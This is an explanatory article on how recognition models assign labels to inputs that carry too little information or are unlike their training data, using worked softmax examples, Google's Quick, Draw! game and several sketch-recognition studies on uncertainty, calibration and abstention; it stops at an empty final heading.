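# How recognition models respond to inputs that carry too little information or do not resemble their training data

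## How a recognition model turns an input into a guess

A recognition model, also called a classifier, is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a drawing or a sound recording, one label from a fixed list called the label set. The label set for a simple classifier of pet photographs might contain only "cat" and "dog". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with adjustable constants. Training runs the network on many labelled examples and makes small changes to the constants until the network's answers mostly match the labels.

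After training, the program returns a label for almost any input in the right format. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, describe this as the key function of such models and also as a drawback, since they return a label even where it is probably wrong. This can happen when the input contains too little information, such as a single pencil line that could be the start of nearly any drawing. It can also happen when the input is unlike the training data, as when someone shows a fox to the pet classifier. The fox photograph may be sharp and well lit, with enough information for any person to recognize the animal.

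### From pixels to a label

The program receives a drawing as a grid of numbers, one for the darkness of each pixel. The network passes the grid through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by learned constants called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple operation, such as replacing every negative sum with zero. In image networks, the early layers tend to respond to edges and short curves, and the later layers to arrangements of them. The numbers that come out near the end are called features, and each one measures how strongly a learned pattern is present in the input.

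Take an invented recogniser with three labels (bicycle, eyeglasses, ladder) and just two features, one for circles and one for straight bars. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, most of them without such a tidy name. Suppose a finished drawing of a bicycle gives 2 for circles and 2 for bars. The last layer turns these into one raw score per label, called a logit:

- bicycle: (1.5 × circles) + (0.5 × bars) = 4
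- eyeglasses: (1.5 × circles) − (0.5 × bars) = 2
- ladder: (−1 × circles) + (1 × bars) = 0

In this example, bars count against eyeglasses and circles count against ladders. Each sum normally also includes a bias term, a constant the layer adds whatever the input is, but all three bias terms are zero here to keep the arithmetic short.

Logits can be negative or very large, so they are no use as probabilities. The standard conversion is a formula called softmax, which *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) traces in neural networks to work of 1989 and 1990. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total:

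softmax(zᵢ) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For the bicycle, the three powers are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63.0. Dividing each power by this sum gives 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The program returns "bicycle", and its confidence is the largest of the three results, 0.867.

Confidence depends only on the highest probability, while entropy measures how spread out all the probabilities are. Entropy is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign flipped, and is measured in bits. It is zero when one label has all the probability, and with three labels it peaks at 1.58 bits, when each has a third. The table adds two more drawings, a short straight line and a hay cart with plenty of wheels and planks.

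| Drawing | Circles, bars | Logits (bicycle, eyeglasses, ladder) | Softmax outputs | Label returned | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished bicycle | 2, 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | bicycle | 0.64 bits |
| One short line | 0, 0.4 | 0.2, −0.2, 0.4 | 0.346, 0.232, 0.422 | ladder | 1.54 bits |
| Hay cart | 3, 3 | 6, 3, 0 | 0.950, 0.047, 0.002 | bicycle | 0.30 bits |

The model gives the line a label too, "ladder", though the entropy of its output is close to the maximum. It makes a worse error on the cart, which it labels "bicycle" with more confidence than it does the real bicycle.

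### Why no output means "none of these"

Softmax divides by the total, so its outputs always sum to one. If one label's probability falls, the combined probability of the others must rise by the same amount. The model has no label for carts, so it cannot assign any probability to the drawing being a cart.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because its outputs depend only on the differences between them. Subtracting 10 from every logit of the finished bicycle gives −6, −8 and −10, but the outputs are still 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. An input that fits "bicycle" well can therefore produce the same outputs as one that fits every class poorly, with "bicycle" the closest match.

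The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) calls the premise behind this the closed set assumption. A model that classifies cats and dogs, for example, is built as if no other classes exist. One fix is to add a label for everything else, but that label needs training examples, and there is no limit to the things that are neither cat nor dog. Valdenegro-Toro expects a network with this extra label to do well on the kinds of foreign input its developers chose and to fail on other kinds, and recommends it only when developers know what foreign inputs to expect. Another option is to replace softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each label. These probabilities need not sum to one, so they can all be low at once. But a hay cart can still get a high probability for some label if the features for wheels and bars are high.

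### What a confidence of 90 percent promises

A confidence of 0.9 means a nine-in-ten chance of being right if the model is calibrated, which means that its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses the example of weather forecasts: on the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 60 percent chance of rain, it rains 60 percent of the time.

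The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. For the finished bicycle, the penalty is −ln 0.867, or about 0.14. The penalty reaches zero only when the probability reaches one, so training keeps pushing the logits further apart even on examples that the network already gets right. Valdenegro-Toro names this penalty, combined with labels that assign all the probability to one class, as a source of overconfidence.

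Even if developers fix that and the model ends up calibrated, its confidence matches its accuracy only on average over many inputs. Say the invented recogniser gives a confidence of 0.9 to 1,000 drawings and gets 900 of them right, which is perfect calibration at that level. Of the 1,000 drawings, 980 are finished, with 896 right, and 20 are single strokes, with 4 right. The program reports 90 percent confidence on the single strokes but gets only 20 percent of them right, and the overall figure doesn't show this. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, doesn't show it either. It groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size, so 20 strokes among 1,000 drawings barely affect the result.

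Gopalan and Hu give the medical example of a disease predictor that is calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for a small group of patients with a certain history. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) remark in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a patient wants to know how reliable the result is in her own case. Multicalibration is a stricter standard that also requires calibration within each of many subgroups. It helps with rare inputs only if someone has included their subgroup and has enough data on it.

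A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless. Gopalan and Hu point out that a predictor that ignores its input and always gives the average label frequency is perfectly calibrated. Calibration also depends on the source of the data, so a model that is calibrated on one source may not be calibrated on another. In a 2019 experiment by Ovadia and colleagues, which Valdenegro-Toro repeated, calibration error grew as the corruption of test inputs increased over five levels, across several methods for estimating uncertainty.

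### Too little information, or an unfamiliar source

A low-information input is compatible with many labels, so even an ideal observer could not reliably choose the right one. The best it could do is apply Bayes' rule. Under this rule, the probability of a label given the input is proportional to how often that label produces the input multiplied by how common the label is. How common a label is, called the label prior, is in practice the share of training examples that carry it. If bicycles, eyeglasses and ladders all begin with a straight line equally often, the line does not help tell them apart, and their probabilities depend only on the prior. If half of all drawings are ladders, the correct output is then "ladder" at 50 percent, and no network could improve on it.

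Even when evidence sounds strong, the conclusion can depend mostly on the prior. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a virus test that is right 80 percent of the time, used in a population where one person in a thousand is infected. Someone who tests positive has about a 0.4 percent chance of being infected.

An out-of-distribution input, or OOD input, is one that comes from a different source than the training data. This definition concerns the source and leaves open how much the input contains, so the two properties can occur separately or together:

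| | Informative | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A finished bicycle | The opening stroke of a drawing |
| **Unfamiliar** | A fox, for a model with no fox label | A blank canvas, often |

Whether an input is uninformative, unfamiliar or both depends on the training set. The first stroke of a drawing carries little information, and it is also unfamiliar to a model unless the training data included unfinished drawings. A blank canvas is usually both, but a form reader trained on thousands of empty boxes has "empty" as one of its labels, so a blank is as clear an input as any other. An input can also be unfamiliar when the model has the right label for it. Valdenegro-Toro's examples include a model that is trained on photographs of real dogs and then given drawings of dogs. The model may fail to recognize them even though "dog" is one of its labels.

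The distinction matters most when a system can abstain, or decline to answer. Hendrickx and colleagues trace abstention to 1970 and separate it into two kinds. Ambiguity rejection applies in regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and label, and novelty rejection applies to inputs too dissimilar to the training examples. These match the uninformative column and the unfamiliar row fairly well, except that ambiguity rejection also covers cases where the model is too simple for its task. A rule that withholds every label with a confidence below 0.5 would stop the recogniser from calling the pencil line a ladder, but the recogniser would still label the hay cart a bicycle.

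### More training data or more input

Researchers usually describe the same contrast as two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin for dice, comes from chance or ambiguity in the data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and it is the only one of the two that more training examples can remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the question about the word.

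When the network has only the pencil line to go on, its uncertainty is irreducible, like the uncertainty about the coin. A million more training drawings would teach the network more exactly how often ladders start this way, but the line would still be ambiguous. One more stroke might resolve the ambiguity. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the general case with two classes that overlap when a model has one measurement but separate when it has a second. Uncertainty is therefore "irreducible" only for a fixed input. Adding a measurement also gives the model more to learn, so it needs more data.

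A network whose only answers are cat and dog would need training photographs of foxes, and a label for them, to recognize the fox. Showing it ten more photographs of the same animal would not help.

Researchers now disagree about whether the split between the two kinds of uncertainty is well defined. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argued in *Position* that popular definitions of the two kinds contradict each other even in toy examples, and that "irreducible" uncertainty becomes reducible once a system can ask its user a question. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) keeps the split as a working taxonomy but acknowledges that it often depends on the chosen class of model. Young (2026) proved in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty is inconsistent with the usual measure of it, and divided epistemic uncertainty into a part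 that more data of the same sort removes and a part that only data from elsewhere removes.

Young's division suits the fox. More photographs of cats and dogs, in any quantity, would leave the problem where it was.

### One number for both problems

A softmax output does not show why its probability is spread across several labels. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the example of a coin. A person who is certain that the coin is fair and a person who has no idea of its bias both give heads a probability of one half. An abstention rule based only on this number cannot be used to decide whether to ask for another stroke or send the case to someone with a longer list of labels.

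*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) tests this difference with a set of 60,000 training images that lie between two handwritten digits, each with several conflicting labels, mixed in equal number with ordinary digits from the standard MNIST collection. The OOD inputs are pictures of clothing, which are absent from the training data. The ordinary digits roughly correspond to the finished bicycle, the ambiguous digits to the opening stroke, and the clothing to the fox, while nothing corresponds to the blank canvas. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* points out that a network trained on this mixture correctly learns to give low confidence on much of its training data, so high entropy becomes a weaker sign that an input is OOD.

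To compare such signs, researchers compute an OOD score, a number meant to rank inputs by how unlike the training data they seem. They measure how well the score works by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random familiar one. If two familiar images score 0.1 and 0.3, and two OOD images score 0.2 and 0.9, then three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network only on ordinary digits, showed it images of clothing, and used entropy as the score. The AUROC was 0.97, but some clothing images had very low entropy and some malformed digits had high entropy.

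A high AUROC of this kind is little evidence that a detector can find ambiguous inputs. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022), scores based on softmax separated ambiguous images from ordinary ones well. Three detectors that compare a network's internal activity with its activity on the training data did poorly at that task but were good at finding OOD inputs. Softmax scores can miss OOD inputs because networks sometimes map a foreign image to nearly the same features as a familiar one, and so give both nearly the same score. A system that has to detect both ambiguous and OOD inputs probably needs two measurements.

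## A single straight line in the drawing game Quick, Draw!

Quick, Draw! is an online game that Google released in 2016, in which a player draws something and a neural network tries to guess what it is. *Introducing the Kaggle “Quick, Draw!” Doodle Recognition Challenge* (Deselaers and Walker, 2018) describes the rules. The player gets six randomly chosen words, such as "dog" or "car", has 20 seconds to draw each one, and earns a point for each drawing the computer recognizes in time. A synthetic voice reads out guesses while the player is still drawing, so the network often has to label a drawing of a single stroke.

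By 2018 players had made more than a billion drawings, and Google had published 50 million of them. *The Quick, Draw! Dataset* lists the 345 labels used for the published drawings. Most are names of objects, but others include "circle", "square", "zigzag" and "line". A player asked to draw a line can therefore finish in one stroke, though the same stroke may be the side of a ladder if the player was given a different word.

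### What the game guessed

In four of the six rounds shown in a classroom video about the game, the voice guessed "line" first. In one of those rounds, it then guessed string bean, water slide, pencil, magic wand, marker, paint brush and asparagus before saying "Sorry, I couldn't guess it." The video's transcript records only the speech, so the drawing has to be inferred. Nearly all the guesses are long, thin objects, which is consistent with a long, thin drawing that had few details to set it apart.

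The apology marks the end of the 20 seconds. The voice had already offered eight labels by then, so the apology hardly counts as an abstention. Because the game doesn't penalize wrong guesses, the program gains little by withholding them.

The guesses took other paths in the three other rounds that began with "line". In one, the next guesses were ocean, eraser and pillow, followed by the correct answer, "tent". In another, the voice guessed nose, socks, string bean, the Eiffel Tower and peanut before it reached "tree". In the last, it guessed ocean, canoe, pool and hot tub, and the round ended without a correct answer. The live model evidently used something besides straightness, perhaps the tilt of the stroke or a bend in it.

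"Magic wand" is not among the dataset's 345 published labels, so the live game's label set is slightly different. The dataset is an imperfect guide to the game in other ways too.

### From a drawn line to two points

Google published the drawings in a raw form and in a simplified form, along with the steps that lead from one to the other. The raw form is a list of pen positions with a time in milliseconds for each. Take an invented line that starts 200 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 300 from the top, and ends at 500 and 450. The preparation changes it as follows:

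1. Shift the drawing to the top-left corner. The line now runs from (0, 0) to (300, 150).
2. Scale it, by the same factor in both directions, until the largest coordinate is 255. The factor is 0.85, and the line runs from (0, 0) to about (255, 128).
3. Place new points along the stroke, one pixel apart. This gives roughly 286 points.
4. Simplify the stroke with the Ramer–Douglas–Peucker algorithm, using a tolerance of 2 pixels.

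The algorithm in the last step joins the two ends of a stroke with a straight segment and finds the point farthest from it. If that point is more than 2 pixels away, the algorithm keeps it and repeats the procedure on each side. Otherwise it deletes all the points between the ends. A hand-drawn line that wobbles by less than 2 pixels therefore comes out as two points, such as (0, 0) and (255, 128), with one displacement between them.

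The two points preserve the line's slope and, because they stay in order, the direction in which the player drew it. They don't preserve its original length, its position on the screen or its timing. A line half as long in the opposite corner, with the same slope and direction, would produce the same two points. Discarding size makes sense because players use phones, tablets and large monitors, and Google notes that raw drawings vary greatly in size as a result. A finished drawing still keeps the relative sizes of its parts, but a single line has no other parts to compare it with.

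A single straight line has one segment, far fewer than the average drawing of a mountain, book or whale in the dataset. In *Quick, Stat!*, Fernandez-Fernandez, Victores and colleagues (2019) counted the straight segments in every drawing from these three categories and found averages of 18 for mountains, 42.5 for books and 45 for whales.

Google also published a tutorial on training a recogniser on these drawings, and its code for preparing them removes still more information. Elecfans' *如何针对涂鸦识别问题构建基于RNN的识别器*, a Chinese translation of the tutorial, reproduces the code, which stretches width and height separately so that each runs from 0 to 1, then keeps only the differences between successive points. The invented line becomes a step of 1 to the right and 1 down, as does any other line that slopes down to the right, at whatever angle. Perfectly horizontal and vertical lines are exceptions,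 because the code doesn't stretch an axis along which the drawing has no extent. Every straight line therefore becomes one of eight inputs: left, right, up, down or one of the four diagonals.

If one end of a line meant to be level is one pixel lower than the other after the simplification, the stretching turns that pixel into the full height of the drawing. The network then receives the same numbers as for a steep diagonal.

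The publisher Packt describes the tutorial's network as a stack of convolutional layers, then LSTM layers, then softmax. The convolutional layers combine points that are close together in the sequence, and the LSTM layers carry information from one point to the next. This design suits a drawing with dozens of segments, where the order of the strokes may help to identify the object, but a straight line gives the network a sequence with only one entry.

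### What is known of the live model

Google's accounts of the live game's model are much less detailed. MIT Technology Review's *Want to Understand AI?* (2016) reported that the game ran on a learning system Google used for character recognition, which analysed the strokes as well as the shape. Bustle described a video in which the game's makers said that the order and direction of the strokes also affect the guess. *Digital Ink Recognition in ML Kit* (Trăichioiu, 2020) announced a handwriting tool for app developers that uses the same underlying technology as the game and takes strokes, not images, as input. According to Google's documentation, the tool's input includes a time for each pen position, and its output is a ranked list of candidates with confidence levels.

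So the live model probably receives more information about the line than the simplified dataset contains. None of these descriptions states how many layers the model has, how it handles size and position, or what share of the drawings in its training data were unfinished. Jongejan, Rowley and colleagues, who built the game, write only that they trained the network on a few hundred concepts and hoped to add more.

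According to the tutorial, the game accepts a drawing as soon as the score for the player's word passes a fixed threshold, even if another label has a higher score. A player whose word is "pencil" could in principle win with one stroke while "line" still had a higher score. The tutorial does not give the threshold, but it says that a recogniser whose top guess is right about 70 percent of the time is good enough for the game, because players can keep adjusting their drawings.

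### How far one stroke narrows the choice

Suppose an ideal observer sees the first stroke of a drawing and knows how people draw all 345 things. To apply Bayes' rule, it needs the prior probability of each label and the probability that a player asked to draw it would begin with a plain straight line.

Equal priors are reasonable here because the game picks its words at random, and they are close to the proportions in the dataset. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Quick, Draw!* lists 50,426,266 drawings, an average of about 146,000 per label, and Fernandez-Fernandez and colleagues found between 116,000 and 129,000 for each of the three labels they used. The tutorial makes the priors exactly equal by taking 10,000 training drawings from every label.

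The other figures in this calculation are invented. Suppose that a player drawing "line" starts with a plain line 95 percent of the time. Another 20 labels are stick-like, such as pencil, sword and string bean, and players start each of these with a plain line 40 percent of the time. For each of the remaining 324 labels the figure is 3 percent. Equal priors cancel out, so the probability of "line" is its own chance divided by the total:

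0.95 / (0.95 + 20 × 0.4 + 324 × 0.03) = 0.95 / 18.67 ≈ 0.051

"Line" is the most likely label, at only about 5 percent. Each stick-like label has a probability of about 2 percent. The other 324 labels have less than 0.2 percent each but add up to 52 percent, so the drawing is more likely than not to be of something that isn't stick-like.

The stroke reduces the entropy over the game's 345 labels from log₂ 345, or 8.43 bits, to 7.43 bits. It therefore supplies one bit of information, as much as a hint that ruled out half the labels and left the other half equally likely. The best single guess would be right about one time in 20. Five guesses, "line" and four stick-like labels, would include the right answer about 14 percent of the time.

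Now suppose the line is the finished drawing. The chance that a player asked to draw a line would produce it can stay at 0.95. The chance falls to 0.02 for the stick-like labels, because few people leave a sword or a pencil as a single stroke, and to 0.0001 for the others, to allow for the occasional player who gives up.

| Label | Chance of a plain line as opening stroke | Probability given that stroke | Chance of a plain line as whole drawing | Probability given that drawing |
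|---|---|---|---|---|
| "line" | 0.95 | 5.1% | 0.95 | 68.7% |
| Each of 20 stick-like labels | 0.4 | 2.1% | 0.02 | 1.4% |
| Each of 324 other labels | 0.03 | 0.16% | 0.0001 | 0.007% |
| Entropy that remains | | 7.43 bits | | 2.46 bits |

The probability of "line" is now about 69 percent, and the drawing has supplied about 6 bits of information. The marks on the screen are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from knowing that the player has stopped.

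Some drawing formats can record whether a drawing is finished. Hugging Face describes one that Google used for Sketch-RNN, a network that produces drawings. Each step consists of two distances and a pen state, which can be down, lifted, or end of drawing. A recogniser that received the end-of-drawing state could in principle answer "line" at 69 percent for a finished drawing and at 5 percent for an opening stroke. The tutorial's format marks the end of each stroke but not the end of the drawing. In the live game, a long pause after the line would be some evidence that the player had finished, if the model uses timing data.

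The figures in the first pair of columns are guesses, but an experiment with Sketch-RNN supports the idea that simple beginnings fit many objects. In *Teaching Machines to Draw*, Ha (2017) gave the same circle and square to several versions of the network, each trained to draw a different kind of object. The versions turned these shapes into parts of ants, flamingos, helicopters, owls, couches and paint brushes. The experiment is evidence of what a circle could become, but it did not measure how often people start an owl with a circle, which is the number Bayes' rule requires.

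### The same line with a different list

How strongly a line supports the label "line" also depends on which other labels are available. If the list contained only "line", "snail" and "octopus", and players began each of the last two with a plain line 3 percent of the time, as before, the opening stroke would give "line" a probability of 0.95 / 1.01, or 94 percent. This is higher than with 345 labels because there are fewer alternatives, even though the stroke fits "line" no better.

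Removing "line" from the full list has the opposite effect. A finished drawing of a plain line would then leave 20 stick-like labels, such as "pencil" and "sword", with under 5 percent probability each, and the entropy would be about 5 bits instead of 2.46. The drawing would still be a good line, but the remaining labels would fit it poorly.

Fernandez-Fernandez and colleagues give a real example of a short list, having trained a network on drawings of only mountains, books and whales, although they did not test single lines. The network's scores for mountains were highest when the drawing had few strokes and fell as players added more. A few strokes are a good sign of a mountain when the only alternatives are a book and a whale. On Google's full list, the same strokes could also fit "tent", "triangle" or "zigzag".

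### Training on unfinished drawings

An ideal observer knows how people begin their drawings, but a network has to learn this from examples. The logarithmic training penalty pushes the network towards the right proportions. Suppose that 100 training drawings are reduced to the same two points, with 60 labelled "line" and 40 labelled "pencil". The network must give all 100 the same answer because their inputs are identical. If it assigns probabilities of 0.9 to "line" and 0.1 to "pencil", the average penalty is 0.98. With 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.67, the lowest possible.

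A network trained to that point assigns each label a probability equal to its share of the training examples that look the same. If those examples are all finished drawings, the invented figures imply that it learns to give "line" a probability of 69 percent. It will assign the same probability when the line is an opening stroke, although "line" is then right only 5 percent of the time. Such a network could be perfectly calibrated on finished drawings and still be badly overconfident for the first second or two of every game.

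One hobby programmer dealt with this problem while building a one-player version of the drawing game Pictionary, in which the network guesses after every stroke. He trained it on Google's drawings at every stage of completion. A snail drawn in six strokes became six training examples, all labeled "snail", and the first contained only the opening stroke. He also rescaled each stage as if it were a complete drawing. Otherwise, the first stroke of a snail would have stayed as small as it is in the finished picture, whereas a player's first stroke would have filled the frame.

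The network reached an accuracy of about 60 percent on held-out drawings at mixed stages of completion. Its builder expected considerably higher accuracy on complete drawings, which is plausible because many drawings can't be reliably identified at an early stage. However, an opening stroke that outlined a mane was enough for the network to answer "lion", probably because few other drawings start that way. The builder expected the first stroke of an Eiffel Tower to be enough as well, but the first strokes of a snail to help little.

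His training set contained 4,096 examples per label and counted each stage of a drawing as a separate example, which introduces a bias. Fernandez-Fernandez and colleagues found that mountains average 2.09 strokes and books 7.21. At those averages, 4,096 examples would include about 1,960 first strokes of mountains but only about 570 of books. The network would learn from the stroke count alone that a one-stroke drawing is more than three times as likely to be a mountain as a book.

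The bias would favour "line" even more. If "line" takes one stroke and every other label takes five, then "line" supplies five times as many opening strokes as any other label. With the invented figures from the table, the network would learn to give "line" a probability of about 21 percent after a plain opening stroke, although the correct probability for a randomly chosen word is still 5 percent. The builder's suggested alternative was to use each drawing only once, at a randomly chosen stage. That would not remove the bias, because a one-stroke drawing would always appear as an opening stroke. Using an equal number of opening strokes from every label would remove it.

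Google's dataset already contains some unfinished drawings. Deselaers and Walker explain that the computer often recognizes a drawing before the player has completed it, so the stored drawing may be nearly finished or only a fraction of the object. They think this is probably fairly common among the drawings the game marked as recognized. But these fragments are a selective sample, because each was distinctive enough for the game to recognize. The first rail of a ladder would enter the dataset by itself only if the network recognized it as a ladder or the player stopped there. A recognizer trained on the published drawings as they are would probably give "line" a probability between the table's 5 and 69 percent, perhaps nearer 69.

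The labels also contain errors. Each drawing is automatically labelled with the word that the game showed, whatever the player drew, and Deselaers and Walker found pictures of saws labelled "see saw". Some plain lines in the dataset must have labels that no one could guess from the drawing.

### When a line is unfamiliar, and when it is a complete answer

The first stroke of a bicycle drawing carries little information. For a model trained only on finished drawings, it is also out-of-distribution (OOD), so an OOD score might flag it.

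Once the drawing has been prepared as input for the model, an opening stroke may be identical to a finished drawing of a line, and the dataset has many of those. When the two are identical, any score computed from the prepared input is the same for both, so even a better detector could not tell them apart from that input. The model needs either unfinished drawings in its training data or a signal that the player has stopped. Even then, it can at best lower its confidence on an opening stroke until more strokes arrive.

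A single line would be easier to detect as unusual if none of the labels resembled a line. Most drawings of books and whales have dozens of segments, so a single segment would probably stand out in a dataset of only those two classes. Even counting segments might catch it, though this would miss a well-drawn fox, which could have as many segments as a book or a whale.

A single line is enough input for some recognisers. Google's documentation for the handwriting tool describes a pen-gesture classifier whose nine classes include "strike" and "verticalbar". One stroke is a complete gesture for this classifier, and the stroke's angle matters a great deal. The tutorial's preparation would be a bad choice here because it can turn a nearly level stroke and a nearly upright one into the same diagonal.

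## Sketches drawn in four seconds and recognised stroke by stroke

People often can't draw enough in four seconds for anyone else to name the object. *SEVA* (Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues, 2023) measured how recognition improves when people have longer to draw. The researchers showed 5,563 online participants photographs of objects with their names, such as "lion" or "banjo", and asked for a recognizable sketch of each. Each participant had 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds per sketch. The collection has 89,797 sketches of 128 concepts, and those made under longer limits have more strokes on average. Nearly 90 percent of participants used a mouse or trackpad, so people might be able to draw more in four seconds with a pencil.

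### How well people and models did

A group of 1,709 people, a third of whom had also drawn for the study, tried to name the objects in 8,192 of the sketches. Each viewer picked an answer from a menu of 1,854 object names and could make up to four more guesses.

| Time limit | Accuracy | Entropy of pooled answers | Closeness in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 3.1% | 1.958 | 0.628 |
| 8 seconds | 8.2% | 1.814 | 0.701 |
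| 16 seconds | 13.9% | 1.690 | 0.750 |
| 32 seconds | 19.9% | 1.555 | 0.787 |

Each doubling of the time limit adds five or six percentage points of accuracy, so the gain per second falls from about 1.3 points between 4 and 8 seconds to less than 0.4 between 16 and 32.

The last column is about 0.5 when all labels are equally common among the answers, and higher when labels related to the right one are more common. Viewers were nearly always wrong about the four-second sketches, but they tended to name objects similar to the right one, so the sketches carried some information, though seldom enough to pick out one label.

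An accuracy of 3.1 percent is also better than it looks. Random picks from 1,854 labels would be right about 0.05 percent of the time. The accuracy is also the share of right labels among all the labels viewers gave, so someone who typed the right answer and four others added one correct label and four incorrect ones to the count.

Mukherjee and colleagues gave the same task to 17 vision models. For each model, they trained a simple classifier on features from near the end of the network, using sketches from the collection. This classifier also nominally had 1,854 labels, but its training sketches covered only 128 of them, and it never gave any of the others. A direct comparison of accuracy would therefore favour the models, because they were in effect choosing from a list one-fourteenth as long as the viewers'.

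For this reason, Mukherjee and colleagues compared patterns instead, such as whether models and people failed on the same concepts. Like people, the models did better on more detailed sketches. The models that best predicted which sketches people would recognise also came closest to matching human uncertainty. But no model agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another.

### Varied answers and low confidence

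Mukherjee and colleagues calculated the entropy in the table by pooling all the answers for the 16 sketches of one concept under one time limit and measuring how spread out they were. They did the same for each model, using the one label it gave to each sketch, so this is not the entropy of a softmax output. The human figures have no stated unit, so their fall is more informative than their size.

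Suppose a model is shown 16 four-second sketches of lions and labels eight "lion" and eight "dog", each with a confidence of 0.99. The pooled labels have an entropy of one bit, although each softmax output has less than a tenth of a bit if the remaining 0.01 goes to one label. If the model instead labels all 16 "lion" with a confidence of 0.1, the pooled labels have zero entropy, although its confidence is very low for every sketch. The models' higher pooled entropy on sparse sketches therefore shows that their answers varied more, but it doesn't show that their confidence fell.

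*SEA* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports the probabilities a zero-shot classifier assigned to individual sketches of six concepts from the SEVA collection, including giraffes and guitars. Such a classifier matches images to label names without any training on labelled sketches. Its average probability for the right label rose from 0.17 at 4 seconds to 0.37, 0.64 and 0.75 at the longer time limits. Individual sketches varied widely, with one four-second hat getting 0.994 and an eight-second hat 0.137. These figures don't show how confident the classifier was in its top answer, because when the right label gets 0.17, one wrong label could get 0.8 or the rest could be spread over dozens.

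Park and colleagues also found an average of only 0.29 for drawings from Google's Quick, Draw! dataset, compared with 0.86 for sketches that volunteers had 60 to 80 seconds to make. They attribute the low average to the many incomplete drawings in the dataset.

### Asking for another stroke

Viewers in the SEVA study had to judge each sketch as it was. In Sketch-QA, the task used by Sarvadevabhatla, Surya and colleagues (2018) in *Deep Recurrent Models of Pictionary-style Word Guessing*, viewers instead saw the first stroke of a drawing and could either type a guess or ask for the next stroke. They could keep or change a guess as more strokes appeared, and were told to guess as early and as often as needed. The experiment produced 16,624 sequences of guesses from 1,108 people, covering 160 kinds of object.

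Viewers usually waited until they had an answer they would keep, so about 78 percent of the sequences contain only one distinct guess. They guessed early on drawings of cactuses, strawberries and telephones, and late on axes, envelopes and ladders. A ladder has a simple shape, but its first few lines could belong to many things.

By the last stroke, 67 percent of the guesses matched the label exactly, or 78 percent counting synonyms and partial matches. This is far above the 19.9 percent for SEVA's 32-second sketches, but the conditions were easier because Sarvadevabhatla and colleagues started from drawings that an earlier study had selected as unambiguous, and they counted only the final guess.

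On 1,204 of the finished drawings, a sketch classifier was right 88 percent of the time and people 77 percent. Sarvadevabhatla and colleagues attribute this difference to the labels, because the classifier chose from a fixed list while people could type any word.

The researchers also trained a network to imitate the viewers. For each stroke at which a viewer had not yet guessed, the correct output was a special "no guess" symbol. The network's outputs matched the viewers' 62 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for a network that processed each stage of the sketch separately. The network learned a form of abstention, but it did so by imitating when people guessed, and people sometimes guess wrong.

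### The fewest strokes that identify an object

In *Sketch-Epitomes*, Sarvadevabhatla and Babu (2015) replayed drawings stroke by stroke to find when a classifier recognised them. They defined a drawing's category-epitome as the drawing at the earliest stage from which the classifier's label was right and stayed right until the end. For one aeroplane drawn in nine strokes, the classifier was right after the second stroke, wrong after the third, and right from the fourth onwards, so the epitome has four strokes and a score of 4/9, or 0.44.

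The median score was below 0.5 for 21 of the 50 kinds of object tested, and below 0.75 for 40 of them. Apples and boomerangs had a median of zero, the score a drawing gets when its first stroke is enough for it to be recognised. Bicycles and bridges needed a much larger share of their strokes.

These scores probably make drawings look more economical than they are. Sarvadevabhatla and Babu could compute an epitome only for the 60 percent of finished drawings that the classifier got right. The method also keeps strokes in the order the person drew them, so an epitome may include some that add nothing.

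*Sketching without Worrying* (Bhunia, Koley and colleagues, 2022) tested a network that matched sketches of shoes to photographs. The network ranked the right photograph first for 33 percent of complete sketches. Stopping each drawing at the point that gave the best ranking raised the figure to 43 percent, and choosing the best subset of its strokes raised it to 66 percent. Adding a stroke made the ranking worse in 43 percent of instances.

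In *PSDoodle* (Mohian and Csallner, 2022), the person drawing decides when to stop. This tool searches a collection of app screens for ones that contain the icons a user sketches. After each stroke, a network with 23 labels displays its three best guesses, and the user can accept one or keep drawing. Mohian and Csallner counted how many strokes the network needed:

| Icon | Strokes in a full drawing | Strokes until the right label ranks first | Strokes until it is in the top three |
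|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar (head and shoulders in a ring) | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Share | 7.0 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Settings | 5.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Forward | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The averages for the right label can include only drawings that the network recognized at some stage. It later mislabeled some of these drawings. For the "cancel" icon, the network was wrong about 25 percent of test drawings after the last stroke, but it never labeled 21 percent correctly at any stroke. It had labeled the other 4 percent correctly at an earlier stroke.

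### Wald's sequential test

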